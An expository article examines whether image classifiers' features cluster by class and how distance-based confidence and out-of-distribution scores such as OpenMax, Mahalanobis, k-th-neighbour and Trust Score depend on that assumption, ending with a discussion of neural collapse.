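# The clustering assumption in image classifiers and the natural images that break it

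## What it means for features to cluster by class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "red fox". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with settings learned from labelled images. Classifiers make mistakes, so people who rely on them want to know whether to accept each label. Many methods for deciding this rely on the clustering assumption. Under this assumption, the network turns each image into a point in a space, points of the same class gather in one place, and a label deserves more trust the closer the image's point lies to the training points of that class. Natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people recognize easily but classifiers mislabel, are a hard test of this assumption.

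Such a check would be useful because models tend to be confident on kinds of data they have never seen, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) observes. The book also has a section on using distances in feature space to estimate a model's uncertainty.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as 150,528 numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the image, computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid at each position, and sets negative results to zero. The output is a stack of maps, each marking where a local pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer does the same to those maps, so it responds to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to combinations of those combinations.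 Near the end, the network averages each map to a single number, which leaves 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a widely used design. Transformer networks instead cut the image into patches and mix information between them, but they also end with a fixed-length list of numbers.

These numbers are the image's features. If each one serves as a coordinate, the image becomes a point, and the space of all such points is the feature space of that layer. Every layer has its own. The one that matters most for questions of trust belongs to the penultimate layer, the last layer of features before the class scores. Write h for the features an image has there. The network then computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class k:

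zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here wₖ is a list of weights for class k, bₖ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. On the most widely used version of the ImageNet benchmark, which by the count of Mucsányi and colleagues has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images, there are 1,000 such scores. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

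pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest pₖ. That largest value is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline measure of confidence. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the MSP is 0.94.

The MSP does not measure how familiar an image is. Suppose the constants bₖ are zero and a second image has features twice as large as those of the first. Its logits are 8, 2 and 0, and its MSP is above 0.99. The second point may lie far from every training image, yet its MSP is higher, because the logits depend on which side of a boundary a point lies and how far past it, and that distance has no limit. Softmax also cannot assign any probability to "none of these", because the probabilities of the known classes sum to one for any input. These limitations make it appealing to use a distance-based score, which measures trust by how far an image's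 features lie from stored training features or from class averages.

Whether such a score means anything depends on the feature space, which no person designs. Duin and Pękalska, in *The Science of Pattern Recognition*, describe a feed-forward network as handling representation in its early layers and generalisation in its output layers, with training optimising both together. The usual training objective rewards a high probability for the right class and has no term for distances between images. Training may still gather each class into a tight cluster, an effect known as neural collapse, but one has to measure whether it does.

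### Purity and compactness

"The features cluster by class" can mean that images in the same region of feature space belong to the same class (purity), or that images of the same class lie in the same region (compactness). Neither property implies the other, though people often confuse them.

In a feature space with two coordinates, the class "bus" might have four training images, with two yellow school buses at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and two red double-deckers at (10, 0) and (11, 0). A second class, "lorry", has images at (5, 5) and (6, 5). Every small neighbourhood contains a single class, so the arrangement is pure. A straight line at height 2.5 separates the buses from the lorries, so a classifier with a linear last step can have perfect training accuracy. But the bus class is not compact, because it consists of two tight groups with a wide gap between them. The average of the four buses is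 (5.5, 0), in the middle of the gap, where there is no bus. If images were scored by their distance to the class average, an image at exactly that point would get the best score.

Classes can also be compact without being well separated. For example, two huskies might sit at 0 and 2 on a single coordinate, two wolves at 1 and 3, and two buses at 100 and 102. Each class is compact because it spans only two units, while the full set spans more than a hundred. But the husky and wolf ranges overlap, so a new image at 1.5 is close to both classes, and its position gives little indication of which label is right.

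Both properties come in degrees and depend on the size of the region considered. A region is always pure if it contains a single image and never pure if it covers the whole space.

### The compactness hypothesis and the cluster assumption

The older of the two precursors is the compactness hypothesis, which comes from Soviet work on pattern recognition, a field that later merged into machine learning. Mottl, Seredin and Krasotkina, in *Compactness Hypothesis, Potential Functions, and Rectifying Linear Space in Machine Learning*, credit it to Emmanuel Braverman, whose paper on teaching machines to recognise visual patterns appeared in 1962. The name was in print by 1963, when Aizerman, in *Automatic control learning systems*, called the hypothesis profound because it opened a way to describe learning mathematically without depending on any particular machine.

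Decades later, Robert Duin and Elżbieta Pękalska made the idea precise. In *Object Representation, Sample Size, and Data Set Complexity*, they write that similar real-world objects have similar representations. The hypothesis relies on a continuous mapping, in which a small change in an object produces a small change in the numbers that represent it. A second assumption is that a small enough change in an object does not change its class. The pattern-recognition site 37steps gives the example of a chair, which does not become a table when slightly modified.

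So the hypothesis goes from objects to positions, as compactness does, but it is weaker than compactness as defined above. It requires only that similar objects be close, and two members of one class may be quite dissimilar. 37steps explicitly allows a class to form one large domain or several unconnected sub-domains. The sub-domains are unconnected if no path of small modifications leads from some members to others without leaving the class. The school buses and double-deckers would satisfy the hypothesis.

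The compactness hypothesis does not guarantee purity either. That would require what Duin and Pękalska call the "reverse compactness hypothesis", that similar representations come from similar objects, which they say can fail even where the original holds. Duin (2010), in slides for a conference talk, lists the two as separate assumptions and calls the reverse one "true representation". It usually fails because a representation discards information. According to 37steps, very different objects may end up close together if the representation omits an aspect that distinguishes them, such as their weight. Duin and Pękalska's *Structural Inference of Sensor-Based Measurements* identifies this as the main cause of class overlap, in which objects of different classes receive identical features. A network that computes 2,048 features from 150,528 numbers also produces a heavily reduced representation,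 but the effect on purity depends on which differences the network discards, not how many.

The forward direction, from close inputs to close features, can also fail in practice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2020) starts from an earlier observation about perturbed adversarial images, which are photographs altered by small computed changes so that a classifier misclassifies them. The altered image is very close to the original in pixels, but their features move apart in the higher layers. A network can be mathematically continuous and still so steep in places that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the features.

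The other source of the idea is the cluster assumption in semi-supervised learning, where a few examples are labelled and many are not. In one simple method, self-learning, a classifier labels the unlabelled points and then trains on those labels. Chapelle (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, notes that if the method maximises the margin (the gap between the boundary and the nearest points), self-learning pushes the boundary away from the unlabelled points. This helps only if the boundaries between real classes tend to run through sparsely populated areas. Chapelle and Zien (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, built algorithms on that assumption, including one that uses gradient descent to search for a boundary in low-density regions. They called the cluster assumption key to success in the field.

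In his lecture slides *A Taxonomy of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Chapelle states the cluster assumption as the claim that two points in the same cluster, meaning two points linked by a path through a high-density region, are likely to share a label. He treats this as equivalent to requiring that decision boundaries lie in low-density regions, whereas Mey and Loog treat low-density separation as one specific instance of the cluster assumption. In either form, the assumption says that each cluster holds one class, but it doesn't limit how many clusters a class can have. Buses that form two separate clusters therefore satisfy the cluster assumption as easily as they satisfy the compactness hypothesis.

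Neither ancestor, then, asserts that each class has a single tight region of its own. That stronger demand does appear as a training target. Bui and colleagues split a network into a part f that produces features and a part g that classifies them, and they add a term called global compactness, the average over pairs of training images of

wᵢⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖

in which the weight wᵢⱼ is 1 for two images of the same class and about −0.01 for two images of different classes. Training that minimises this sum pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart, the second far more gently than the first. They add Chapelle's low-density requirement on g as a further, separate part of the objective. Confusingly, they call that part "the clustering assumption", so the name covers purity alone in their paper and a much larger claim in discussions of trust.

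### Measuring clusters, and measuring scores

Two simple measures pick up the two properties. The variance ratio compares the spread inside classes with the spread between them. With N images, hᵢ the features of image i, m(yᵢ) the average of its class and m the average of all images, the two spreads are

W = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − m(yᵢ)‖²

B = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖m(yᵢ) − m‖²

and the ratio is W/B. Zero means that every class has shrunk to a point. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of images whose closest other image belongs to the same class:

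A = (1/N) · (number of i for which the nearest j ≠ i has yⱼ = yᵢ)

The variance ratio mainly measures compactness, and nearest-neighbour accuracy mainly measures purity. Either can look good when the other is poor, so a paper that reports only one has tested only part of the assumption. In the example of buses and lorries, nearest-neighbour accuracy is 100%, but the variance ratio is about 3, which is poor. With the huskies, wolves and buses, the ratio looks very good, at about 0.0005, because the dogs are so much farther from the buses than from each other. Nearest-neighbour accuracy there is only 33%, because each husky's nearest neighbour is a wolf and each wolf's is a husky.

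Two other measures are used to evaluate the trust score itself. Suppose the score should be high for recognition errors, meaning images that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The errors are then the positive cases and the correct answers are the negative ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two errors score 9 and 4, and four correct answers score 5, 3, 2 and 1, the error scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

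AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the ranking keeps correct answers out of the top positions. Precision is the share of true errors among the images flagged so far, and recall is the share of all errors found so far. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each error. In the example, the first image flagged is an error (precision 1) and the third is the other one (precision 2/3), so the AUPR is 0.83. If each of the four correct answers is replaced by ten with the same score, the AUROC is still 0.875, but the AUPR falls to 0.58 because ten correct answers are now flagged before the second error. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of errors among all images, which falls from 0.33 to 0.05. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that share.

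### The argument from clustering to trust

With these terms in hand, the reasoning behind distance-based scores comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training images of a class form a compact region of their own.
2. New images of that class land in that region.
3. Images that the classifier will misread, and images of classes it never saw, land away from every region.

Therefore the distance from an image's features to the region of the predicted class tells how far to trust the prediction.

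Premise 1 requires both compactness ("a compact region") and purity ("of their own"). Some methods work with less. For example, having buses form two groups doesn't hurt a score based on the nearest stored training image, but it does hurt one based on the class average.

The old compactness hypothesis supports premise 2. 37steps argues that, as a sample of a compact class grows, some training example comes arbitrarily close to any new member, and that the nearest-neighbour classifier then performs well. Duin and Pękalska also report a classical result that, with enough training data and a proper distance, the error of the nearest-neighbour rule is at most twice the lowest error possible. The result requires training and future objects to come independently from one fixed distribution, a condition they call very strong. They also warn that with too few examples, there is no guarantee that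 each object has even one close companion. For example, a photograph of a bus from an odd angle may have none.

The argument depends most on premise 3, the outlier premise, which has the least support from either tradition. Under premises 1 and 2, images of a class land near their region. It does not follow that any image landing near the region belongs to the class, which is what the conclusion requires. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 new images correctly, and 855 of those 900 land close to the region of their class. Premises 1 and 2 hold equally well whether 5 or 95 of the 100 misclassified images land close to the region of the class they are mistaken for. If 5 do, then 855 of the 860 nearby images are classified correctly, or 99.4%, and distance is an excellent guide. If 95 do, then 855 of the 950 nearby images are classified correctly, or 90%, which is the same as the classifier's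 accuracy on all 1,000 images.

There is also no obvious reason why training should make premise 3 true for unknown classes. A network that has to tell school buses from foxes can do so by yellow paint and straight edges. If the training set contains no excavators, nothing in training rewards the network for preserving the differences between a school bus and a yellow excavator, so an excavator's features may fall among those of the buses. Defenders of the premise can reply that a network trained to separate a thousand classes has to preserve many differences, perhaps enough to separate most new objects as well. That is a reasonable expectation, but whether it holds depends on the particular network and images, and cannot be determined from geometry alone.

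For known classes, the argument works only if premise 2 has exceptions and those exceptions fall in the empty space between regions. If premise 2 always held and the last layer labeled every region correctly, the classifier would never misclassify an image of a known class, so there would be no such errors to detect. If a misclassified fox image lands in the middle of the dog region, a distance-based score will pass it as a typical dog.

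## How confidence and open-set methods use distance between features

Between 2015 and 2022, researchers proposed five methods that use the clustering argument to check a classifier's predictions. All five leave an existing classifier's weights unchanged and compare each new image with stored information about the training images. OpenMax is for open-set recognition, which is classifying images of known classes while rejecting images of classes absent from training. The Mahalanobis score and the k-th-neighbour score are for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from a different source than the training data. The Trust Score is for detecting recognition errors on known classes. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors replaces the classifier's final decision with its own and measures how well the training data support it.

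### Why the authors preferred features to softmax

The immediate motive for OpenMax was fooling images, artificial pictures in which people cannot recognise anything but which networks assign to an ordinary class with near certainty. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, took them as evidence that no threshold on softmax probability can reliably identify unknown inputs. In one of their examples, a real picture from the baseball class has a softmax probability of 0.94 and a fooling image has 1.0.

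They therefore looked for a layer in which fooling images would be outliers. Pixel values were unsuitable because an adversarial image has almost the same pixels as its original. Softmax output was unsuitable because an image can get a high probability just by having low scores for all the other classes. A single class score was also unsuitable because fooling images reach high values on it.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" uses the complete list of raw class scores, which it calls the activation vector. It also calls this layer the penultimate one because only softmax follows it, but in this report's terms the scores are the logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the scores for other sharks, whales and large fish along with its own, and leaves the scores for birds and baseballs low. The process that generates a fooling image raises one class's score without reproducing the rest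 of this pattern. The image's activation vector therefore lies far from the average for that class, even though its score for the class is high.

This is a good argument that fooling images are outliers, but it is much weaker for natural photographs. An unmanipulated photograph of an unfamiliar shark species would raise the scores for sharks, whales and large fish. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an image from an unknown class can land close to the average of a related known class.

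Papernot and McDaniel (2018) also point out in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that a network can give two classes equal probability either because the image is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. The probabilities don't distinguish these cases, but the image's neighbours in feature space might.

### Distance from a class average

OpenMax begins with a calibration stage. For each class k, it averages the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly, which gives the mean activation vector μₖ. It then measures how far each of those images lies from μₖ and keeps only the largest distances, 20 per class in the main experiments. To these it fits a Weibull distribution, a curve that extreme-value theory (the statistics of unusually large or small values) provides for such tails. The fitted curve converts any distance d into a probability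 that an image is an outlier for class k:

Fₖ(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τₖ)/λₖ)^κₖ)

The fit determines the shift τₖ, the scale λₖ and the shape κₖ. The probability is zero for distances below τₖ. Each class needs its own curve because a distance that is normal for a spread-out class may be extreme for a compact one.

At test time, OpenMax revises the logits of the α highest-scoring classes, with α = 10 in the experiments. If class k has rank i and logit vₖ, the revised logit is ωₖvₖ, where

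ωₖ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · Fₖ(dₖ)

Whatever this removes from the known classes goes to a new class numbered 0, "unknown":

v₀ = Σₖ vₖ(1 − ωₖ)

Softmax then runs over the known classes and the new one together. Suppose the top-ranked class has a logit of 10 and the image has an outlier probability of 0.8 for it. Then ωₖ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the class keeps 2.8 and the unknown class receives 7.2. With an outlier probability of 0.05, the class would keep 9.55. (The algorithm as printed has the exponential alone in place of Fₖ, which would penalise the closest images most. The formula above follows the description that Bendale and Boult give in words.)

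OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" gets the highest probability, or if the highest probability falls below a threshold. The threshold is meant to catch unknown objects that resemble a known class, since their activation vectors may be near the class average but weak overall.

OpenMax depends on each class being compact around a single mean and on unknown images lying away from those means. Bendale and Boult considered the objection that a shark looks very different from the side and with its jaws open. They replied that the relative strength of the related classes should vary less between views than the image itself does, and they left the use of several means per class to future work. They also proved that OpenMax limits the risk of accepting images whose activation vectors are far from those of the training data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that unknown images will be far away.

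Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images, 15,000 images from 360 categories absent from training, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. But half of the images it was supposed to reject were artificial, so the total is a poor guide to performance on natural photographs. Bendale and Boult say that OpenMax is unlikely to reject unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones. They also found that it often rejected ordinary ImageNet photographs that the network had misclassified, especially those with several objects, such as a picture of an agama lizard and a jeep.

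The Mahalanobis score also uses class means, but it measures distance in units of the data's own spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean features μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies around the class means and how the features vary together:

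Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_c)(hᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

Here the inner sum runs over the training images of class c, and N is the number of all training images. The score of a new image with features h is

M(h) = max_c [−(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

The Mahalanobis confidence score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the nearest class mean, so a higher score means more confidence. If the features have variance 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation, an image two units from the mean along the first coordinate has a squared distance of 1. An image two units away along the second has a squared distance of 4, because images of a known class rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction.

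A piece of algebra explains both the formula and its advantage over softmax. Assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, with the shared covariance Σ. The log of the probability density of h under class c is then, up to a constant,

μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h

The first term is a weighted sum of the features and the second is a constant for each class, so together they have the form of a logit. The third term grows without limit as the features move outwards, but it is the same for every class, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum over classes. Without this term, which the Mahalanobis score keeps, softmax can be confident about an image that fits no class.

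The algebra shows that Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't follow, and Lee and colleagues say only that a network with a softmax layer might have Gaussian features. As evidence, they show that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as the network's own softmax on three small-image datasets. They also plot the features of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and find ten clearly separated groups. These results support premise 1 (compact, separate classes), at least for such datasets, but they don't test where unknown images fall in feature space.

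The results for unknown images looked very strong. Lee and colleagues measured the share of unknown images a score detects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and unknown images from LSUN, a dataset of scenes, that share rose from 45.6% with ODIN, the best earlier method, to 90.9% with theirs. ODIN slightly alters each image to raise its top softmax probability, then uses that probability as the score.

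Much of the gain came from two additions to the basic distance. The first alters the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to its nearest class mean, because known images are expected to respond more strongly to this change than unknown ones. The second combines the scores of several layers using learned weights. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as the unknown, the MSP detected 32.5% of the unknown images, the plain Mahalanobis score 54.5%, ODIN 86.6%, and the Mahalanobis score with both additions 96.4%.

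The weights also depended on advance knowledge of the unknown images. Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 known images and 1,000 images from the same unknown source as the test. When they tuned on perturbed adversarial images instead, detection of the LSUN scenes fell from 90.9% to 56.6%, though ODIN reached only 31.6% under the same restriction. The 56.6% figure is more relevant when the kind of unknown image isn't known in advance.

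Of the five methods, the Mahalanobis score relies on the strongest assumption about the shape of the classes. Each class must form a single cluster around its mean, and all the clusters must have the same shape and orientation. The score would fail on the bus class described earlier, whose mean lies in the gap between two groups.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used a statistical test to check the Gaussian assumption and found that the features of each class do not follow a normal distribution. In large samples, such tests detect even harmless deviations, so the Mahalanobis score's poor performance on ImageNet is better evidence against the assumption. With a standard ResNet-50, the score's AUROC was 0.55, little better than guessing.

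Their alternative has no class means and no covariance. It stores the penultimate-layer features of the training images, scaled to length one:

z = h/‖h‖

For a new image, it sorts the stored points by their distance to z and uses the distance to the k-th nearest as the score:

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The threshold is the distance within which 95% of known images fall, so setting it requires no unknown images. The usual measure of failure is FPR95, the share of unknown images that also fall within this distance and are wrongly accepted.

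The method needs known images to lie close together. Without scaling, known images can lie far apart because their feature vectors tend to be longer than those of unknown images. In the ImageNet experiments, scaling lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues compared the scores using ImageNet as the source of known images and four sources of unknown images: plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-ups of textures. The energy score uses only the logits, taking the log of the sum of their exponentials. The figures are FPR95 in per cent, so lower is better.

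| Training | Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | MSP | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Standard | Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| Standard | Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 |
| Standard | k-th neighbour | 59.8 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis | 57.2 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 36.4 | 63.2 |
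| Contrastive | k-th neighbour | 30.2 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 15.6 | 38.5 |

The main result of the paper is the drop from 63.2% to 38.5% in the last two rows. Both rows use a network with supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. With standard training, the k-th-neighbour score has a better average than the energy score only because it does so well on textures. It does worse on the other three sources, and its overall AUROC is lower (0.844 against 0.862). The method therefore works best when training has produced the clusters it relies on. Class Anchor Clustering, another training method, is also designed to produce such clusters.

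In principle, the score tolerates a class that forms several groups, but a large k weakens this advantage. Sun and colleagues use k = 1,000 on ImageNet, which has about 1,280 training images per class. If a class split into two equal groups, each would have about 640 images, so the 1,000th neighbour of any member would lie outside its own group. Images in both groups would then score as less familiar than images in an equally tight, undivided class.

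The outlier premise is as necessary here as it is for the Mahalanobis score. Sun and colleagues state it openly, writing that distance-based methods assume OOD images to be relatively far from the known data. Their theoretical result needs it as well. They prove that the k-th-neighbour rule makes the same decisions as an optimal classifier built from the estimated densities, provided that the density of unknown images is

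p_out(z) = c₀ if p_in(z) < c₁, and 0 otherwise

Here p_in is the density of known images, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. Under this condition, unknown images are spread evenly over the regions where known images are rare and never appear where known images are common. The proof justifies using distance if the outlier premise holds, but it provides no evidence for that premise.

### Comparing the prediction with nearby labels

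The scores described so far mainly measure whether an image is familiar. A classifier can still mislabel a familiar image, so Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and the Trust Score check whether nearby training images support the classifier's label.

Papernot and McDaniel reason that the pixels of a misclassified image still show an object of the right class, so some layer on the way to the output must have moved the image towards the wrong one. Their method therefore inspects many layers. At each layer λ, it finds the 75 training images whose features point in the most similar direction to those of the new image. For every possible label j, it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

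a(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of neighbours at layer λ with a label other than j)

This count is the nonconformity of label j. To interpret it, the method uses a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training, 750 of them in most of the experiments. It computes the nonconformity of each calibration image with its true label, and then the share of those values that are at least as large as the new image's:

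pⱼ(x) = (number of calibration values ≥ a(x, j)) / (number of calibration values)

The method predicts the label with the largest pⱼ, and that value is the prediction's credibility. For example, suppose a network has four layers, so the new image has 300 neighbours in total, and 270 of them show the digit 7. The nonconformity of "7" is then 30. If 150 of the 750 calibration values are 30 or more, p₇ is 0.2. If no other digit has a higher value, the method predicts 7 with a credibility of 0.2.

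Papernot and McDaniel tested this on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers and traffic signs, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On unfamiliar images, credibility was much lower than softmax confidence. The digit network's average credibility was 6% on letters, compared with a softmax confidence of 33%, and 9% on digits rotated by 45 degrees, compared with 31%. The house-number network's credibility was 15% on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 52%, and 18% on rotated house numbers, compared with 33%.

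These averages exaggerate the advantage because the two numbers have different scales. Softmax confidence is above 0.8 for nearly all ordinary test images, but credibility varies widely even among them. Calibration implies that about one ordinary image in ten will have a pⱼ below 0.1 for its true label. A fairer comparison would measure how well each number ranks unfamiliar images below ordinary ones, as the AUROC does.

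The neighbours can also help explain a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet network labels "basketball". The closest training images in the basketball class show players with a similar-looking ball in the air. When the football is cropped out, the prediction changes to "racket", and the closest training images in that class show tennis players in white on a green background. Since the search covered only the predicted class, it doesn't show whether images from other classes were closer.

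Deep k-Nearest Neighbors needs at least some purity in the early layers as well as the last one. It does not need compact classes, because a class can form several groups as long as each has enough members to supply the neighbours. Its version of the outlier premise is that unknown and misclassified images land where the labels are mixed, in at least some of the layers. Distance alone does not lower an image's credibility, because the method only counts the labels of the 75 nearest neighbours, however far away they are. If an unknown object is far from everything but all its neighbours are sevens, the method gives it high credibility.

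The Trust Score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, puts the comparison into a single ratio. For each class, it first discards a fraction of the training images, those in the sparsest areas, where the distance to the tenth-nearest image of the same class is largest. With the images that remain, it computes

ξ = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class)

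The distance to a class is the distance to its closest remaining image. A high ratio means the predicted class is much closer than any other. A ratio below 1 means another class is closer, so the classifier may be wrong.

In a simple example, class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0). The example uses distances to these means, while the Trust Score uses distances to individual training images, although Jiang and colleagues note that distance to a class centre can be substituted. An ordinary image of class A lies at (0.5, 0.5). The classifier predicts A, the distance to A is 0.71, and the distance to B is 3.54, so the ratio is 5.0. Another image of class A lies at (2.1, 0), just past the midpoint. The classifier predicts B, the distance to B is 1.9, and the distance to A is 2.1, so the ratio is 1.1. Using a threshold of 2 means accepting the first prediction, which is correct, and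 flagging the second, which is wrong.

The ratio also falls for images far from both classes. The distance to the other class can exceed the distance to the predicted one by at most 4, the gap between the means, so an image at distance d from the predicted class has a ratio of at most 1 + 4/d. At a distance of 40, the ratio is at most 1.1, which is the ratio for the misclassified image between the classes. The Trust Score therefore detects errors that fall between classes or far outside them. It relies on premise 3 in that errors must land in one of those places, and otherwise relies on purity. Like Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, it still works when a class forms several groups if it uses individual images, but not if it uses class means.

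Jiang and colleagues prove that if the ratio is high enough, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the data, and that if the ratio is low enough, the two probably disagree. Their proof assumes that a point clearly closer to one class's dense region than to another's is more likely to belong to the first class, which is a version of the purity property. They add that even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap, so the theorem does not guarantee that the score will predict errors.

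In their experiments, the Trust Score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence on five standard datasets with few features. On image datasets it brought little or no improvement, and they call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". A shortage of errors cannot explain that result, because the CIFAR-100 network was only 70.5% accurate and got nearly 3,000 of its 10,000 test predictions wrong. Computing the score from a different layer made little difference. Among the five original papers, this is the most direct test of error detection and has the least encouraging result.

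### Where distance-based scores stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still justify these scores in the same way. *ReMaD* (2026) describes Mahalanobis detection as assuming that a trained classifier clusters each class in its penultimate layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that known images gather around centres while OOD images lie farther away. Li and colleagues objected in 2025 that distance from the training features is the wrong thing to measure for an unknown object.

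The formulas for these scores have changed more than the justification for them. *MahaVar* (2026) describes two revisions of the Mahalanobis score. Relative Mahalanobis compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to a reference distribution for all the data. Mahalanobis++, which *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) dates to a 2025 conference, scales the features to length one before computing the distance, as Sun and colleagues did.

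These revisions have helped on average, but the ranking of the scores changes from one network to another. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares scores across a range of ImageNet networks on NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. The average share of unknown images wrongly accepted was 55.8% for the MSP, 49.3% for the k-th-neighbour score, 46.5% for the original Mahalanobis score, 45.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 42.8% for relative Mahalanobis. With DINOv2, a large network that learned its features without labels, relative Mahalanobis wrongly accepted 57.7%, more than the original version (42.4%) or the MSP (48.3%).

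Unknown images are much harder to detect when they resemble the known classes. On *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, the k-th-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.96 for the most extreme unknown images but 0.84 for those nearest to the known classes. A distance-based score should show this pattern, since the premise that unknown images are outliers is most plausible for objects that look nothing like the training data.

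The hardest recent test is *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which takes its unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set. Mahalanobis-family scores were the best for six of the eight networks tested, but they led the next-best score by only 2.1 points for ResNet-50 and 2.8 for the strongest network. Even the best combination of network and score wrongly accepted 64.4% of the unknown images at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones.

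## Whether trained networks cluster their training classes

The argument from clustering to trust assumes that the training images of each class form their own compact region. The best evidence for this is neural collapse, in which the features of all training images of a class converge on a single point. But neural collapse occurs mainly in the last layer of features after long training, and people also apply distance-based scores to earlier layers and to networks trained in other ways.

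### Neural collapse

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is the average over the training images of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. It stays above zero even when the network labels every training image correctly, because p can always move closer to 1, so training can continue past that point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, call this later period the terminal phase of training. Some datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit, so they set the start of the phase at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet.

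They trained three widely used network designs on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. Every class had the same number of images. They used no data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping images during training. As training continued, the penultimate layer showed four trends:

1. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean μₖ, so the spread within classes goes to zero.
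2. The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean m, with the same angle between any two of them. This is the largest angle that all pairs can share. Its cosine is −1/(C − 1) for C classes, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, the angle is just over 90 degrees.
3. The weights wₖ of each class become proportional to μₖ − m.
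4. The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties lead to the other two if the last step of the network is the best linear classifier for the features it receives. The end of the proof is short. Once the weights are proportional to μₖ − m and the constants bₖ have adjusted to them, the class with the largest logit is the one with the largest (μₖ − m) · (h − m). The squared distance from an image to a class mean is

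‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h − m‖² − 2(μₖ − m) · (h − m) + ‖μₖ − m‖²

The first term does not depend on the class, and the last is the same for every class because all the means are equally far from m. The distance is therefore smallest for the class with the largest logit.

A fully collapsed network would satisfy the clustering assumption exactly. School buses and double-deckers would map to the same point, so the class mean would no longer fall in a gap between them. This would remove the main objection to OpenMax and the Mahalanobis score, which represent each class by a single mean.

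Papyan and colleagues also checked the fourth property on test images. The share of these images for which the network and the nearest-mean rule gave different labels fell towards zero during training. The two can still give the same label to an image that is far from every class mean, and that label can be wrong. The final ResNet for ImageNet classified only 64.5% of test images correctly. When both give an image the same wrong label, the image is closer to the mean of that wrong class than to the mean of its own.

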